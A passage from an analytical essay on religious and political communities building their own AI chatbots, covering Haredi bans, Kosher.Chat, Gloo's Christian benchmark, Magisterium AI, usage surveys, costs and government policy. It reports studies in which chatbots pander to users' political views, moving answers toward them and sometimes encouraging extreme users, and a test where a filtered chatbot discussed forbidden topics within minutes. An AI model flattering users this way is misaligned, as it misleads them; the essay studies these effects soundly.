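The computing is still the cheap part, and a congregation could pay for it with a collection. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, one pass through the encyclopedia articles would cost about $165 for the smaller model and $172 for the larger one. At $5 per million, the larger model would cost about $860. Elbouanani and colleagues kept the cost down by compressing the models and training only a small set of added parameters, and ran their experiments on four high-end graphics processors.

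People's time costs more. RightWingGPT needed 578 hand-checked examples. If each took 15 minutes, they would take about 145 hours for someone who knew the community's views well and could write them down clearly. Some of that work has to be repeated for each new base model. Someone must also check that the fine-tuning hasn't weakened the model's safeguards.

Testing is easy to neglect, because a customised model usually looks right on the questions its makers think of. Brookings found Arya's 34 unstable answers by asking 80 short questions three times each. A community could do the same before releasing its own model, and should word some of the questions as a doubtful teenager or a hostile neighbour would, since its members won't all ask like the people who wrote the training examples.

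## What religious communities have done with AI so far

Gab had to turn a political outlook into training examples, and its customers are free to ignore its chatbot. A religious community usually has texts that its members already accept and leaders they are used to obeying, so it should find it easier to build its own AI and get people to use it. Several communities have tried, while others, especially among Haredi Jews, have used the same authority to forbid AI.

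### Bans on AI

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the rabbinical court of New Square, a village in New York State, issued a letter prohibiting AI "in all cases, in every way and form, even via phone". Most of the village's roughly 10,000 residents belong to the Skver Hasidic movement, according to The Forward. Shtetl's *Skver bans followers from using artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that the court's 16 members signed the letter, which named OpenAI and warned of "unlimited heresy". The movement can also put pressure on parents through its schools, which in 2015 reportedly threatened to expel children whose parents broke a set of rules, including a ban on phones without web filters.

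The Gur Hasidic movement issued a more detailed ruling in February 2026. It forbids any dialogue with an AI, even for work or on a company's customer-service line. But members may use some tools that only produce an output, such as an image, if the movement's supervisory centre approves them, Israel National News reports. In their letter, the rabbis complain that many people have found in AI a "new, available and convenient friend". A filter that blocks forbidden subjects wouldn't prevent this, so it makes sense to ban conversation itself. The rule is easy to understand but may be hard to keep, because someone who rings a bank doesn't choose whether a person or an AI answers.

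In January 2026, leaders of four Hasidic dynasties and more than a dozen religious academies met in Lakewood, New Jersey, and planned a communal fast against AI. They also discussed promoting phones that block AI texting services. Keene reports that their concerns extended well beyond heresy and pornography. They hold that studying the Torah is holy partly because it is hard work, so a man who gets his Sabbath talk from a chatbot has skipped the effort that helps make study holy. They also worried that people who get used to an agreeable chatbot will cope badly with friction in a marriage.

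Much of the Lakewood rabbis' complaint is about having a machine do the task at all. These objections would apply just as much to a chatbot with perfectly orthodox opinions, because it would still do the student's work for him. People who expect every dissatisfied community to build its own AI tend to assume instead that the complaint is about the AI's values.

The rabbis had not announced a date for the fast when Keene wrote. Byron (2026) points out in *The Jewish Case Against AI* that their decision didn't bind Haredim elsewhere, some of whom mocked it and argued that AI has kosher uses.

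Many Haredim use AI. In an informal survey in 2025, Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University found that 94% of ultra-Orthodox respondents in the United States used it at least weekly, and that two-thirds asked it about religious law. These figures come from NEWSru.co.il's *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of a Times of Israel report. The true share of weekly users could be much lower, since people who answer an informal survey about AI are probably keener on it than their neighbours. The figures also don't measure how many members of Skver, in particular, disobey their rabbis.

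### Filters that argue back

A few days after the Skver ban, Moishy Goldstein, a Hasidic music producer and teacher in Brooklyn, released Kosher.Chat. It ran on an OpenAI model with what Goldstein called a Jewish filter, and he meant it for everyday questions rather than rulings on religious law. Kosher.Chat left pepperoni out of poems about pizza. When The Jerusalem Post asked for a list of heroes, it named Abraham, Moses, King David and Esther, while OpenAI's own chatbot named people such as Mahatma Gandhi and Martin Luther King.

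Kosher.Chat couldn't satisfy the Skver rabbis, who had banned AI in every form and mentioned Kosher.Chat's supplier by name. It would also have annoyed some other Hasidim. When asked whether Zionism was a positive movement, it gave the view of the late Chabad leader, the Lubavitcher Rebbe, who supported Zionism on security grounds. The Satmar Hasidim reject Zionism for religious reasons and would want a different authority. A developer therefore has to decide whose version of "kosher" to use.

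Filtering companies have tried to make general chatbots acceptable by adding instructions to them. *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026), an investigation for the Israeli news organisation Shomrim, tested one such chatbot in a public computer room in Bnei Brak, a largely Haredi city. The computers had the strictest level of filtering, which had once allowed only email and government websites. The chatbot resisted forbidden subjects at first but discussed them within minutes. It reassured a supposed religious student attracted to men and warned him about conversion therapy. It also described theologies without a supreme being.

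The most awkward answer for the rabbis was about the army. The supposed student felt that Haredim ought to enlist, but said that all his rabbis forbade it. The chatbot cited a rule in Jewish law that in a commanded war even a bridegroom must leave his chamber to fight. A filter for irreligious material would not be expected to block rabbinic law. Blocking this answer would require information about which interpretation the student's own rabbis accept.

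A web filter can block a page that somebody has already classified, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so the filtering company has to rely on the model to follow the instructions in its prompt. Kadous and colleagues' tests suggest that this gives partial control at best. Spiriton tested one system and was trying to make its filter fail, so an ordinary user might see fewer failures, though a curious teenager may try just as hard.

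Stricter filters cause a different problem, which is that some people remove them. David, a 32-year-old Haredi man, told Shomrim that several friends had removed theirs because they made AI less useful at work. In effect, the community had created its own capability gap, which some working members wouldn't accept. Even Binyamin Chuta, a rabbi who strongly opposes AI, said that two of his daughters use it in their graphic design and accounting jobs.

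AI is also appearing in products that rabbis had learned to manage. NEWSru.co.il reports that Nechemia Gottlieb, founder of the filtering organisation TAG, admitted that TAG can't yet control AI effectively. One of his colleagues in Brooklyn had been making devices kosher for ten years before a customer first asked him to remove the AI assistant from WhatsApp. In May 2026, the head of the Satmar Hasidim warned in an emergency broadcast that even a kosher phone could connect its owner to "impurity in a single moment".

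Malki, a 21-year-old interviewed by Shomrim, used AI to help her leave the insular Hasidic community where she grew up. She had learned to think of the outside world as monstrous and was too frightened to contact the organisations that help people leave. She asked a chatbot about jobs, relationships and how to explain her decision to her parents. She was already thinking of leaving, and her parents were trying to marry her off quickly, so the chatbot helped her act on her doubts more than it caused them. That fits the evidence that former Haredim seldom leave because of intellectual arguments. Her story also makes Shlegeris's prediction that communities will monitor members' conversations easier to believe, although one case can't establish how many people have done the same.

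### When the AI knows the law

Chuta expects AI to become more dangerous to religious authority as it becomes more accurate, because a good system will list every rabbinic opinion on a question and people will follow the easiest one. He says a rabbi would never set out the opposing views and let the questioner choose. Accuracy may already be less of an obstacle, since chatbots have passed a test made up of real exam questions from Israel's Chief Rabbinate, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Искусственный интеллект сдал экзамен на раввина* (2026).

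Chabad has made a very different choice from Skver and Gur. In 2025 its representatives asked Moshe Koppel, a professor who heads the non-profit Dicta, to build a chatbot that answers from Jewish religious sources. Koppel says the chatbot, Rav Dicta, is mainly for study and shouldn't replace a living rabbi. Israel National News' *New AI platform brings Jewish tradition into the digital age* (2026) describes another service, linked to Chabad, that connects users to more than 1,000 rabbis.

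The groups probably differ because they want different things from technology. Chabad is known for reaching out to less observant Jews, who will ask ChatGPT if they have no better alternative. Gur mainly needs to keep its existing members. A community that seeks converts or lapsed members has more reason to build an AI than one that wants to keep to itself.

### Gloo and "digital catechesis"

Christian organisations have mostly taken an approach similar to Chabad's, and Gloo, a Colorado company that serves churches, has made the fullest argument for it. Its benchmark paper, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, describes chatbots as instruments of "digital catechesis", or instruction in a faith. A person who asks a chatbot about money, marriage and grief for years gradually learns from it what counts as wisdom and whose authority matters.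 An ordinary safety test would not detect this influence, because each answer may be harmless on its own.

In Gloo's view, chatbots teach a faith called Procedural Secularism. The paper uses this name for answers that avoid religious commitments, put personal choice and well-being first, and rely on the language of therapy or of general agreement. In one example, a user is struggling to forgive a close friend who hurt them. The typical chatbot recommends journaling and perhaps a therapist, and presents forgiveness as a way for the user to feel better. Gloo prefers an answer that treats forgiveness as a duty, citing the Letter to the Ephesians, where Christians are told to forgive as God forgave them. That answer also suggests prayer and a trusted pastor or counsellor.

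This worry is reasonable even if nobody at an AI company dislikes religion. But the paper measured chatbots' answers, not how much those answers change people's beliefs. If they do have an effect, religious people may be more exposed to it. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, 2026) reports two studies with 695 Americans in which the more religious participants were more open to moral advice from AI. The main reason was that they looked for moral guidance from many sources, which might also limit how much any one chatbot could shape them.

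### How Gloo scores a model

In December 2025, Gloo put 807 questions to 20 models. About 57% of the questions called for judgement, like the one about forgiveness, and the rest had a correct answer. The scoring works as follows:

1. Each model answers each question once. Nothing tells it to answer as a Christian.
2. Other AI models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, act as judges. They play experts in seven areas of life. For the general benchmark they use criteria meant to suit people of many outlooks, and for the Christian one they take the role of Christian experts and use Christian criteria.
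3. Judges can also score answers outside their own area. The faith judge, for example, may mark an answer about household budgets if it considers faith relevant.
4. The scores are combined with a geometric mean, which penalises weak spots. Scores of 90 and 40 have an ordinary average of 65, but their geometric mean is 60.

The average model scored 78 on the general benchmark and 61 on the Christian one, a drop of 17 points. Every model scored lower on the Christian version, with drops ranging from 10 points to 22. The size of the drop depended heavily on the subject:

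| Area | Points lost | General score | Christian score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faith | 31 | 79 | 48 |
| Happiness | 21 | 82 | 61 |
| Meaning | 19 | 74 | 55 |
| Finances | 16 | 83 | 67 |
| Relationships | 11 | 84 | 73 |
| Character | 10 | 66 | 56 |
| Health | 5 | 80 | 75 |

Alibaba's Qwen3, a Chinese model, scored highest on the Christian version, at 70. Axios' *Boulder-based Gloo evaluates AI on faith values* reports that Anthropic's Claude did best on that version, but the best Claude model scored 63 in the paper's table.

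### Whether the drop means much

A lower score on stricter or different criteria doesn't show that an answer is bad. The same models would probably also score lower if the judges took the role of Buddhist or Marxist experts. The paper acknowledges part of this, stating that its scores measure how closely models match a chosen worldview rather than whether they are correct.

The judges also favour openly theological answers. According to the paper, an answer can score highly without quoting the Bible, but the paper lists "implicit alignment", meaning advice that agrees with Christian values without giving a religious reason, as one of three recurring weaknesses. Someone who asks how to forgive a friend may be a Hindu or an atheist, so it would be presumptuous for a model to quote Ephesians by default. Gloo has a better case on money, where the advice itself differs and not just the vocabulary.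 Nick Skytland, who leads its AI research, told Axios that chatbots recommend saving or maximising profit, whereas many churches also teach generosity.

Much of the drop might disappear if the user mentioned being a Christian. The paper says that models can write from a religious standpoint when asked, but leaves to future research whether such an instruction would raise the scores. Kadous and colleagues found that one line about the user's faith made a large difference on their own benchmark. If that holds here, a church could fix much of the problem with one sentence, without buying anything.

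Gloo has a commercial interest in the results. Steele Billings, who co-wrote the paper, is president of Gloo's AI business. On the page for its *Flourishing AI Initiative*, Gloo says that no model has reached its threshold of 90 and, further down, promotes its own "values-aligned AI". In the December tests, the only system to score higher on the Christian version than on the general one was a DeepSeek model with Gloo's own guardrails. A company should do well on criteria it wrote itself if it then adjusts its product to meet them. Gloo hasn't published the full set of questions or the models' answers, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

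The basic finding is still believable, because Wingate and colleagues used a different method and also found that chatbots seldom bring up religion. The 17-point figure is much less trustworthy.

The next round of tests, covered in Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative Insights Report* (2026), gives further reason for caution. All 36 models tested by June again scored lower on the Christian version. The best reached 78, and the average drop on faith was 30 points. The overall gap had narrowed, but Gloo calls this ambiguous. It thinks the most likely cause is that the new list included more models with small gaps, but it can't rule out a change in the AI judges' reasoning.

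Two results suggest that the measurements had shifted. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B improved, with scores for some of its answers on faith rising from zero to the 70s or 80s. The parameters of this open-weight model don't change after release, so the improvement must have come from chance, how someone ran the model, or the judges. GPT-5.2's Christian score rose from 66 to 78. Gloo's report lists GPT-5.2 among the models that joined in June, although it was in the December table, and doesn't explain the 12-point rise. A church using this ranking to choose a chatbot could easily be relying on measurement noise.

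### A Christian company on a Chinese model

Gloo has adapted existing models instead of training its own base model to escape Procedural Secularism. In January 2025 Pat Gelsinger, the former Intel chief executive who now helps lead Gloo, said the company had switched from OpenAI's models to DeepSeek's. The South China Morning Post's *China's Qwen and DeepSeek edge out US AI models* reports that Gloo then built its Christian models on DeepSeek's. It adds that China allows only approved churches and screens their sermons.

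Gloo's choice of DeepSeek was fairly sensible, though it seems odd for American evangelicals to get their AI from a country that censors sermons. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so neither the company nor the Chinese government can recall Gloo's copy. Gloo had also shown that it could leave OpenAI without giving up its business.

Gloo relies on DeepSeek for future models and inherits whatever the present one has learned. If DeepSeek stopped publishing its parameters, Gloo would have to find another supplier or fall behind. Buyl and colleagues found that Chinese and American models can assess politically sensitive people differently. A church that supports persecuted Christians in China should therefore test what its chatbot says about them, since Christian fine-tuning might never cover that subject.

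By July 2026, Gloo was letting customers pick any leading model and adding its own guardrails. CBINEWS's *Pat Gelsinger掌舵Gloo，引领信仰组织迈入AI时代* (2026) quotes Gelsinger as saying that leading models quote scripture accurately only 60% to 70% of the time, and that Gloo's added software guarantees 100%. Exact quotation is well suited to software that a community adds to an existing model, because it requires a reliable text of the Bible rather than a model trained to express the community's beliefs.

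Gloo also sells text messaging, fundraising and office software, so its growth doesn't measure how much churches want a Christian AI. Its business is not yet secure. *Church-focused tech company holds stock sale amid losses* (Lykins, 2026) reports that Gloo raised $22.75 million in July by selling seven million shares.

### Whose books the chatbot reads

A community can also choose the texts a model consults without changing the model itself. The makers of HadithGPT, an Islamic chatbot, gave it the hadiths, which are reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Social Justice Webinar* recalls that Muslims immediately objected that hadiths alone can't answer every question about Islam, that the chatbot left out a rich tradition of scholarship, and that such systems make mistakes. Its makers shut it down right away. The hadiths were the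 only Islamic part of the system, and choosing them was a theological decision that the makers apparently made without involving enough scholars. The Arabic models Jais and Silma, which gave more conservative assessments than Western models in Buyl and colleagues' tests, were built by technology developers, not a religious authority.

Magisterium AI, a Catholic chatbot, has lasted much longer. Matthew Harvey Sanders, a Canadian convert to Catholicism, launched it in July 2023 through his company, Longbeard. The part that makes it Catholic is mainly a library, which grew from 3,600 documents in September 2023 to more than 32,000 in 2026. Models from Google and OpenAI read the library and write the answers, according to Forbes' *This Startup Is Building ChatGPT For Catholics*. This method, retrieval, failed to make Truth Social's chatbot conservative, but it ought to work better here because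 Catholic teaching on a given question usually exists in writing and the Church has a recognised order of authority among its texts.

The theologian Kenny Ang studied Longbeard's Magisterium AI with access to the company's internal documents. His paper, *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education* (2025), found the system's answers to hard questions mostly nuanced, though sometimes drawn from too few sources. By April 2025, 510,173 people had used it at least once and 353 had paid accounts. Users had sent it about 2.06 million questions, or roughly four each, so many people must have tried it and stopped. The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025) reported that Longbeard later claimed up to 100,000 users a month, which would be about one in 14,000 of the world's 1.4 billion Catholics.

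Sanders built the system for research, but within weeks people were asking it personal and moral questions. Catholic Stand's *“Magisterium” is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT* reports that many of the system's users are now young laymen who ask about subjects such as pornography and anger, and that the Vatican has not formally approved it. Longbeard is now developing its own model, Ephrem, for 2027. ThePrint's *New AI platform for Catholics will answer spiritual questions, offer readings* (2026) describes it as a personal spiritual companion that will suggest prayers, readings and saints.

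Sanders also wants the Church to rely less on other people's technology. "Whoever owns a system decides what it will and won't say," he says in an interview, *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization* (Shiner, 2026). This fairly describes Magisterium AI's position while it runs on Google's and OpenAI's models. But Longbeard is a private company, so a church that relied on Ephrem would still not own it. Sanders's other proposal would give the Church more say. He wants the Vatican's new AI commission to help create a benchmark of faithfulness to Catholic teaching, drawing on Catholic scholars and universities around the world. Unlike Gloo's benchmark, it would have the Church's authority, and Catholics could use it to judge ChatGPT as well as Ephrem.

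## Whether users, costs and governments favour separate AIs

Gloo, Longbeard and Gab have shown that a fairly small company can offer a chatbot to a religious or political community. Such a chatbot will last only if members use it when they already have ChatGPT on their phones, and if somebody keeps paying for it.

### Which chatbots Americans use

Two surveys from early 2026 asked American adults which chatbots they use. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) counts people who ever use each chatbot, and Epoch AI / Ipsos (2026) counts those who used it in the past week.

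| Chatbot | Ever use (Pew, February) | Used in past week (Epoch AI / Ipsos, March) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 31% |
| Gemini | 24% | 21% |
| Copilot | 17% | 11% |
| Meta AI | 14% | 8% |
| Grok | 8% | 5% |
| Claude | 6% | 3% |
| Character.ai | 3% | 1% |

No church's or party's chatbot appears on either list. In the second survey, 2% of adults said they had used some other service that week. That is a rough upper limit for community AIs, though 2% of American adults is still about five million people.

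Users move between general chatbots. YouGov (2026) asked people which AI tool they prefer, and between February and July Gemini gained 6.8 points while ChatGPT lost 5.9. So habit alone probably wouldn't stop people from trying a community's chatbot.

Republicans and Democrats are almost equally likely to use chatbots. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats do, counting independents who lean towards a party. Good figures for each brand by party are hard to find. EMI Research Solutions (2026), a market-research firm, reports that 18% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats know Grok well, while 19% of each know Claude well. In the firm's 2025 survey, more Republicans (56%) than Democrats (51%) had recently used ChatGPT, the opposite of what we would expect if conservatives were leaving it for being left-wing. But gaps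 of three or five points mean little here, because the firm's results vary enormously with the panel it recruits from. Familiarity with ChatGPT ranged from 26% in one panel to 55% in another.

Grok is the best available test of whether a chatbot with a political reputation can win a mass market, and so far its share is small. Morning Consult's *Grok's Awareness Is Rising Fast, But Conversion Is Not* finds it weak in practical uses, such as shopping and planning a week, and stronger in casual conversation. People who enjoy Grok's opinions may still use another chatbot, such as Gemini, for practical tasks.

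People who work in politics seem to be more partisan about their tools. Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* surveyed 68 campaign professionals and found that Democrats favoured Claude, Republicans favoured ChatGPT, and almost all Grok users were Republicans. About 29% used custom tools built by their own teams or vendors. The sample is tiny, and a custom tool might only draft fundraising emails, but the finding fits CIP's conclusion that institutions have more use for their own AI than individuals do.

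### Choosing an AI that agrees with you

When people have to pick between two partisan chatbots, most pick their own side's. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot for checking news headlines. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but they had different system prompts and could search only news sites from their own side. In one of the paper's two experiments, 293 Americans chose a chatbot after seeing examples of each one's sources, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot, while 64.2% of conservatives and about a quarter of moderates chose the right-leaning one.

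In the other experiment, a chatbot's political side usually made little difference to how much it changed people's trust in headlines. The 412 participants used both chatbots, in random order, and rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale before and after the conversation. Trust rose by an average of 0.93 points when a chatbot correctly confirmed a true headline, and fell by 0.78 when it correctly rejected a false one. However, when a true headline favoured the other party, a chatbot that seemed politically distant from the participant raised trust by less.

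People also believed the chatbots' mistakes. When a chatbot called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when a chatbot correctly confirmed one. A pastor who fears that church members will believe an outside chatbot is probably right, but members would probably believe the pastor's chatbot too, including its mistakes.

The experiment may exaggerate the demand for partisan AI, because it offered no neutral option. Balanced answers lost little approval on most issues in Stray and colleagues' survey, so many participants might have been happy with a third chatbot that used both sets of sources. More than a third of conservatives also turned down the chatbot designed for them.

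People also use AI very little for politics. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* puts politics at about half a percent of American conversations with Claude, 66th out of 189 topics and next to home furnishing. Only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In states that held primary elections in May, the political share rose by about 20%, which would take it from 0.5% to 0.6%. Claude's users are a small and probably unusual group, but ChatGPT's users are unlikely to spend most of their time on politics.

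Religion could be different. A devout person may want religious advice on money, grief or marriage, and a count of conversations about religion would miss those conversations.

### A general model that adapts to each user

People may not need to choose a chatbot that shares their politics if the one they have infers their views and adjusts to them. *AI Pandering* (2026) tested whether ChatGPT and Grok do this, using AI models to play users with various political outlooks. These simulated users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety over several turns, revealing their leanings without naming an ideology. In 60% to 90% of conversations, the chatbot moved towards the user's initial view. It also recommended different news sources to different users and varied how confidently it stated the same fact. The effect appeared quickly and was strongest for users with extreme views.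 The chatbots sometimes encouraged these users to act on their views.

A larger audit suggests that how far a chatbot adjusts to its user's politics depends heavily on the company and the subject. This matters because conservatives would have little reason to build their own chatbot if ChatGPT reliably adjusted to their views after they had used it for a while. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six models. Each simulated user made small talk that revealed a view on one topic, asked a plain question such as "So should abortion be legal?", and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda assigned the views at random and kept the rest of the script the same, so differences in the answers must come from those views or from chance. Two AI judges then decided whether each answer took a position and scored those that did.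 A reply that set out both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal.

On abortion, 0 meant that it should be illegal in all cases and 10 that it should be legal in all cases:

| Model | Answers that took no position | Average scores across types of user, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
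| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Mostly moderate |
| Google's Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

GPT-5.5 agreed warmly with strong liberals but gave strong conservatives answers near the midpoint. Grok gave conservatives the answer they wanted when it answered them, and gave liberals a centrist one. Claude took a position on 35% of questions from strongly conservative users but only 3% of those from everyone else, even though its developer advertises even-handedness. The scores for every model except GPT-5.5 are less certain than they look because they rest on the minority of answers that took a side.

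Timoneda also asked the models whether pineapple belongs on pizza. All six readily moved towards the user's taste, including Gemma, which had refused every question about abortion. So the models can adapt, and their developers hold them back on subjects that could embarrass the company. The models mostly kept their positions on climate change and Nazism whoever was asking, though Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics.

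This weakens the idea that adaptive models will make community AI unnecessary. A church might want its own AI for questions like abortion, though not for ones like pizza. On abortion, a strongly anti-abortion user gets a compromise from GPT-5.5 and no position from Gemma. A community can use a system prompt to ask for more agreement, but it can't count on models adapting unprompted, and that behaviour may change without notice. Grok 3 accommodated liberal users on abortion, but Grok 4.3 stopped doing so.

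Chatbots also adapt to the individual user. If a teenager hints at doubts about the faith, a chatbot may offer better arguments for those doubts. Roughly this happened when Kadous and colleagues' simulated Catholic asked a model to set the Church aside. Adaptive chatbots could therefore satisfy many members while making their leaders more eager for an alternative.

### Why another study found a pull towards the centre

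The Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch reached what looks like the reverse conclusion in his March 2026 article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. In his tests, Grok nudged people towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left. All of them moved hardliners on both sides away from the extremes, even when they had information about the user's politics. He says this remained true after he allowed for chatbots' tendency to flatter and for supporters of different parties using different chatbots.

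Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reports that the chatbots discussed 61 topics from a large American election survey with simulated users. Half of these users had no stated politics, and half had personas based on the beliefs of real Americans. The study then matched users to chatbots using polling data on which chatbots each party's supporters prefer.

James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), objects to the next step. He says Burn-Murdoch estimated each user's final opinion as a weighted average of the user's starting view (80%) and the chatbot's (20%). The research cited for that weighting tested models instructed to persuade people. Aldahoul and colleagues found that ordinary conversations had no detectable effect on voters, so 20% is probably much too high. Rosen-Birch also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring flattery, which seems unfair because Burn-Murdoch says he adjusted for it.

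The two findings contradict each other less than they appear to, because they measure different things. For example, a chatbot might give a stranger an answer of 5 on a ten-point scale, but give an 8 to a hardliner who stands at 10. *AI Pandering* would measure the change in the chatbot's answer, which moves towards the user. Burn-Murdoch would estimate the user's new opinion as 80% of 10 plus 20% of 8, or 9.6, which is a small move towards the centre. If Rosen-Birch describes the averaging correctly, this method could never show a user at the end of the scale becoming more extreme, because any answer below 10 counts as moderation.

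The evidence for flattery is stronger, because it doesn't depend on an assumption about how far people change their minds. None of these studies measured what a real person believes after a year with an adaptive chatbot. A sect's leaders would have some reason to fear even the 9.6 figure, because a chatbot that agrees with most of what a member says is well placed to persuade them on the rest.

### When it pays to build

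A community that wants its own AI has to decide whether the benefit is worth the cost. Leaving aside pride, fear and donors with strong opinions, it should build one if

*members × (value of a better fit − loss from the capability gap) > fixed cost.*

The dollar figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose each member of a church has 1,000 conversations a year with an AI. In 50 of them the church's teaching matters, and an answer that fits it is worth an extra 20 cents, for a gain of $10 a year. In the other 950, the church's model is slightly worse than the best general one, and each conversation is worth half a cent less, for a loss of $4.75. Each member therefore gains $5.25 a year. Fine-tuning an open-weight model, testing it and repeating the work for new base models costs $40,000 a year, mostly in wages. A church with 10,000 members would gain $52,500, enough to justify building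 its own model, but one with 5,000 members would gain only $26,250 and should use a general model instead.

A political movement would lose money under the same assumptions. If only half a percent of its members' conversations are political, as on Claude, a better fit is worth $1 a year to each member and the capability gap costs each $4.98, so every extra member adds to the loss. The movement could avoid this by offering a chatbot for politics alone, while members used ChatGPT for everything else. The capability gap would then hardly matter, and the movement would need 40,000 users to cover its costs. The church would need 4,000 if it did the same.

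Fifty relevant conversations a year may be too high an estimate. Magisterium AI's users had asked it roughly four questions each in almost two years. People are also reluctant to pay for AI of any kind. Epoch AI / Ipsos found that 4% of American adults pay for a ChatGPT subscription themselves. Members might think a better fit is worth $10 and still expect the church to provide it free.

The calculation is very different if the church trains a model from scratch. Suppose that a model with no inherited opinions fits the church a little better, and that this fit is worth 25 cents a conversation. A weak model would cost $50 million a year and lose 5 cents on each ordinary conversation. A model as good as the open-weight one the church would otherwise adapt would cost $1 billion a year.

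| | Fine-tune | Train a weak model | Train a strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of fit, per member | $10.00 | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| Loss from capability gap | $4.75 | $47.50 | $4.75 |
| Net gain per member | $5.25 | −$35.00 | $7.75 |
| Fixed cost per year | $40,000 | $50 million | $1 billion |
| Members needed | About 7,600 | No number is enough | About 129 million |

The figure of 129 million members is too low, because the church could have fine-tuned a model instead. The strong model is worth only $2.50 more to each member than the fine-tuned one, so the church would need about 400 million members, more than a quarter of the world's Catholics, to justify the extra $1 billion. A government or a very rich owner might still build the strong model for reasons this calculation leaves out.

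The cost of running a chatbot also matters. He and colleagues spent about 48 cents per participant on web searches in a session of roughly 20 minutes, and a negligible amount on the language model. At one session a week, that would come to about $25 a year, more than the better fit is worth in the illustration. A chatbot that searched the community's own library instead of the web would avoid most of this cost.

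Epoch AI (September 2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. The decline makes a community's chatbot cheaper to run but does little to reduce the fixed cost of fine-tuning, because the wages of the people who write and check the examples aren't falling at that rate.

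Epoch AI did not measure training costs, but if they fell at the same rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train from scratch would cost about $6 million in two years. By then the model would be two years old, and members would compare it with the latest version of ChatGPT.

How much members lose from the capability gap therefore depends on what they do with AI. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, a lag most people would struggle to notice. In the Epoch AI / Ipsos survey, 62% of people who had used AI that week said they used it for only one or two quick tasks even on their busiest day. The 9% who had ever used an agent that completes tasks by itself are more likely to care about a few months' progress. If agents become normal, the loss from the gap could rise well above half a cent, even if the lag stays the same.

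### Pressure from Washington

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that stops federal agencies from buying models that fail the administration's test of "ideological neutrality". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, proposed a policy that goes beyond government purchases. Under the proposal, companies that steer their chatbots towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" might be deceiving consumers, because they advertise their products as accurate.

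Both measures put companies at risk if they sell one model to everybody and call it neutral. Neither seems aimed at community AI. A church that serves its own members has no federal customers to lose, and a chatbot that calls itself Catholic or conservative has disclosed its objective. Taken literally, the FTC's wording gives developers with strong views a reason to disclose them, which would make openly partisan chatbots more common.

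Who applies the rules may matter more in practice. An opinion piece in The New Republic, which is hostile to the administration, argues that officials will treat "neutral" as meaning "agrees with us". It notes that the FTC's statement mentions xAI only as an example of how companies advertise accuracy, despite Grok's record. It also notes that in 2025 Missouri's attorney general sent demand letters to four companies because their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Lawyers quoted in the piece doubt that some of the FTC's legal theory would survive in court, but companies may comply anyway because a vague rule makes it hard to know what is safe.

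If the pressure moves general chatbots to the right, conservatives will have less reason to build their own, much as Musk's purchase of Twitter weakened the case for Parler. Demand for separate chatbots might then come from the left. Gottfried and colleagues found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lack confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, whereas the parties hardly differed two years earlier. Over the same period, the share of Democrats who lack confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose by 20 points to 74%. In a poll reported by Axios (2026), 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved in the past year. Such distrust doesn't always lead people to build a chatbot, and many of these Democrats may simply use AI less.

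China's government goes much further. Timoneda notes that its rules require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that endangers national unity. An independent church in China would have trouble legally offering its own chatbot, regardless of the sum above.

Chinese policy also affects American communities, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' growing use of these models, citing Airbnb and DoorDash as examples. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

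Those recommendations wouldn't stop a congregation from downloading a Chinese model, but they could affect a religious hospital or university that does federal contract work. A supplier such as Gloo, which built on DeepSeek, might drop Chinese models to keep such customers. Switching looks bearable at first, since by Raschka's estimates, moving from Kimi K3.1 Pro to Amazon's Ergo would put a community another 84 days behind the best closed models. A bigger problem would arise if Amazon and other American companies then stopped publishing their models' parameters, because a community that had given up Chinese models would have no newer model to adapt.

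## Are many differently aligned AIs safer or more dangerous?

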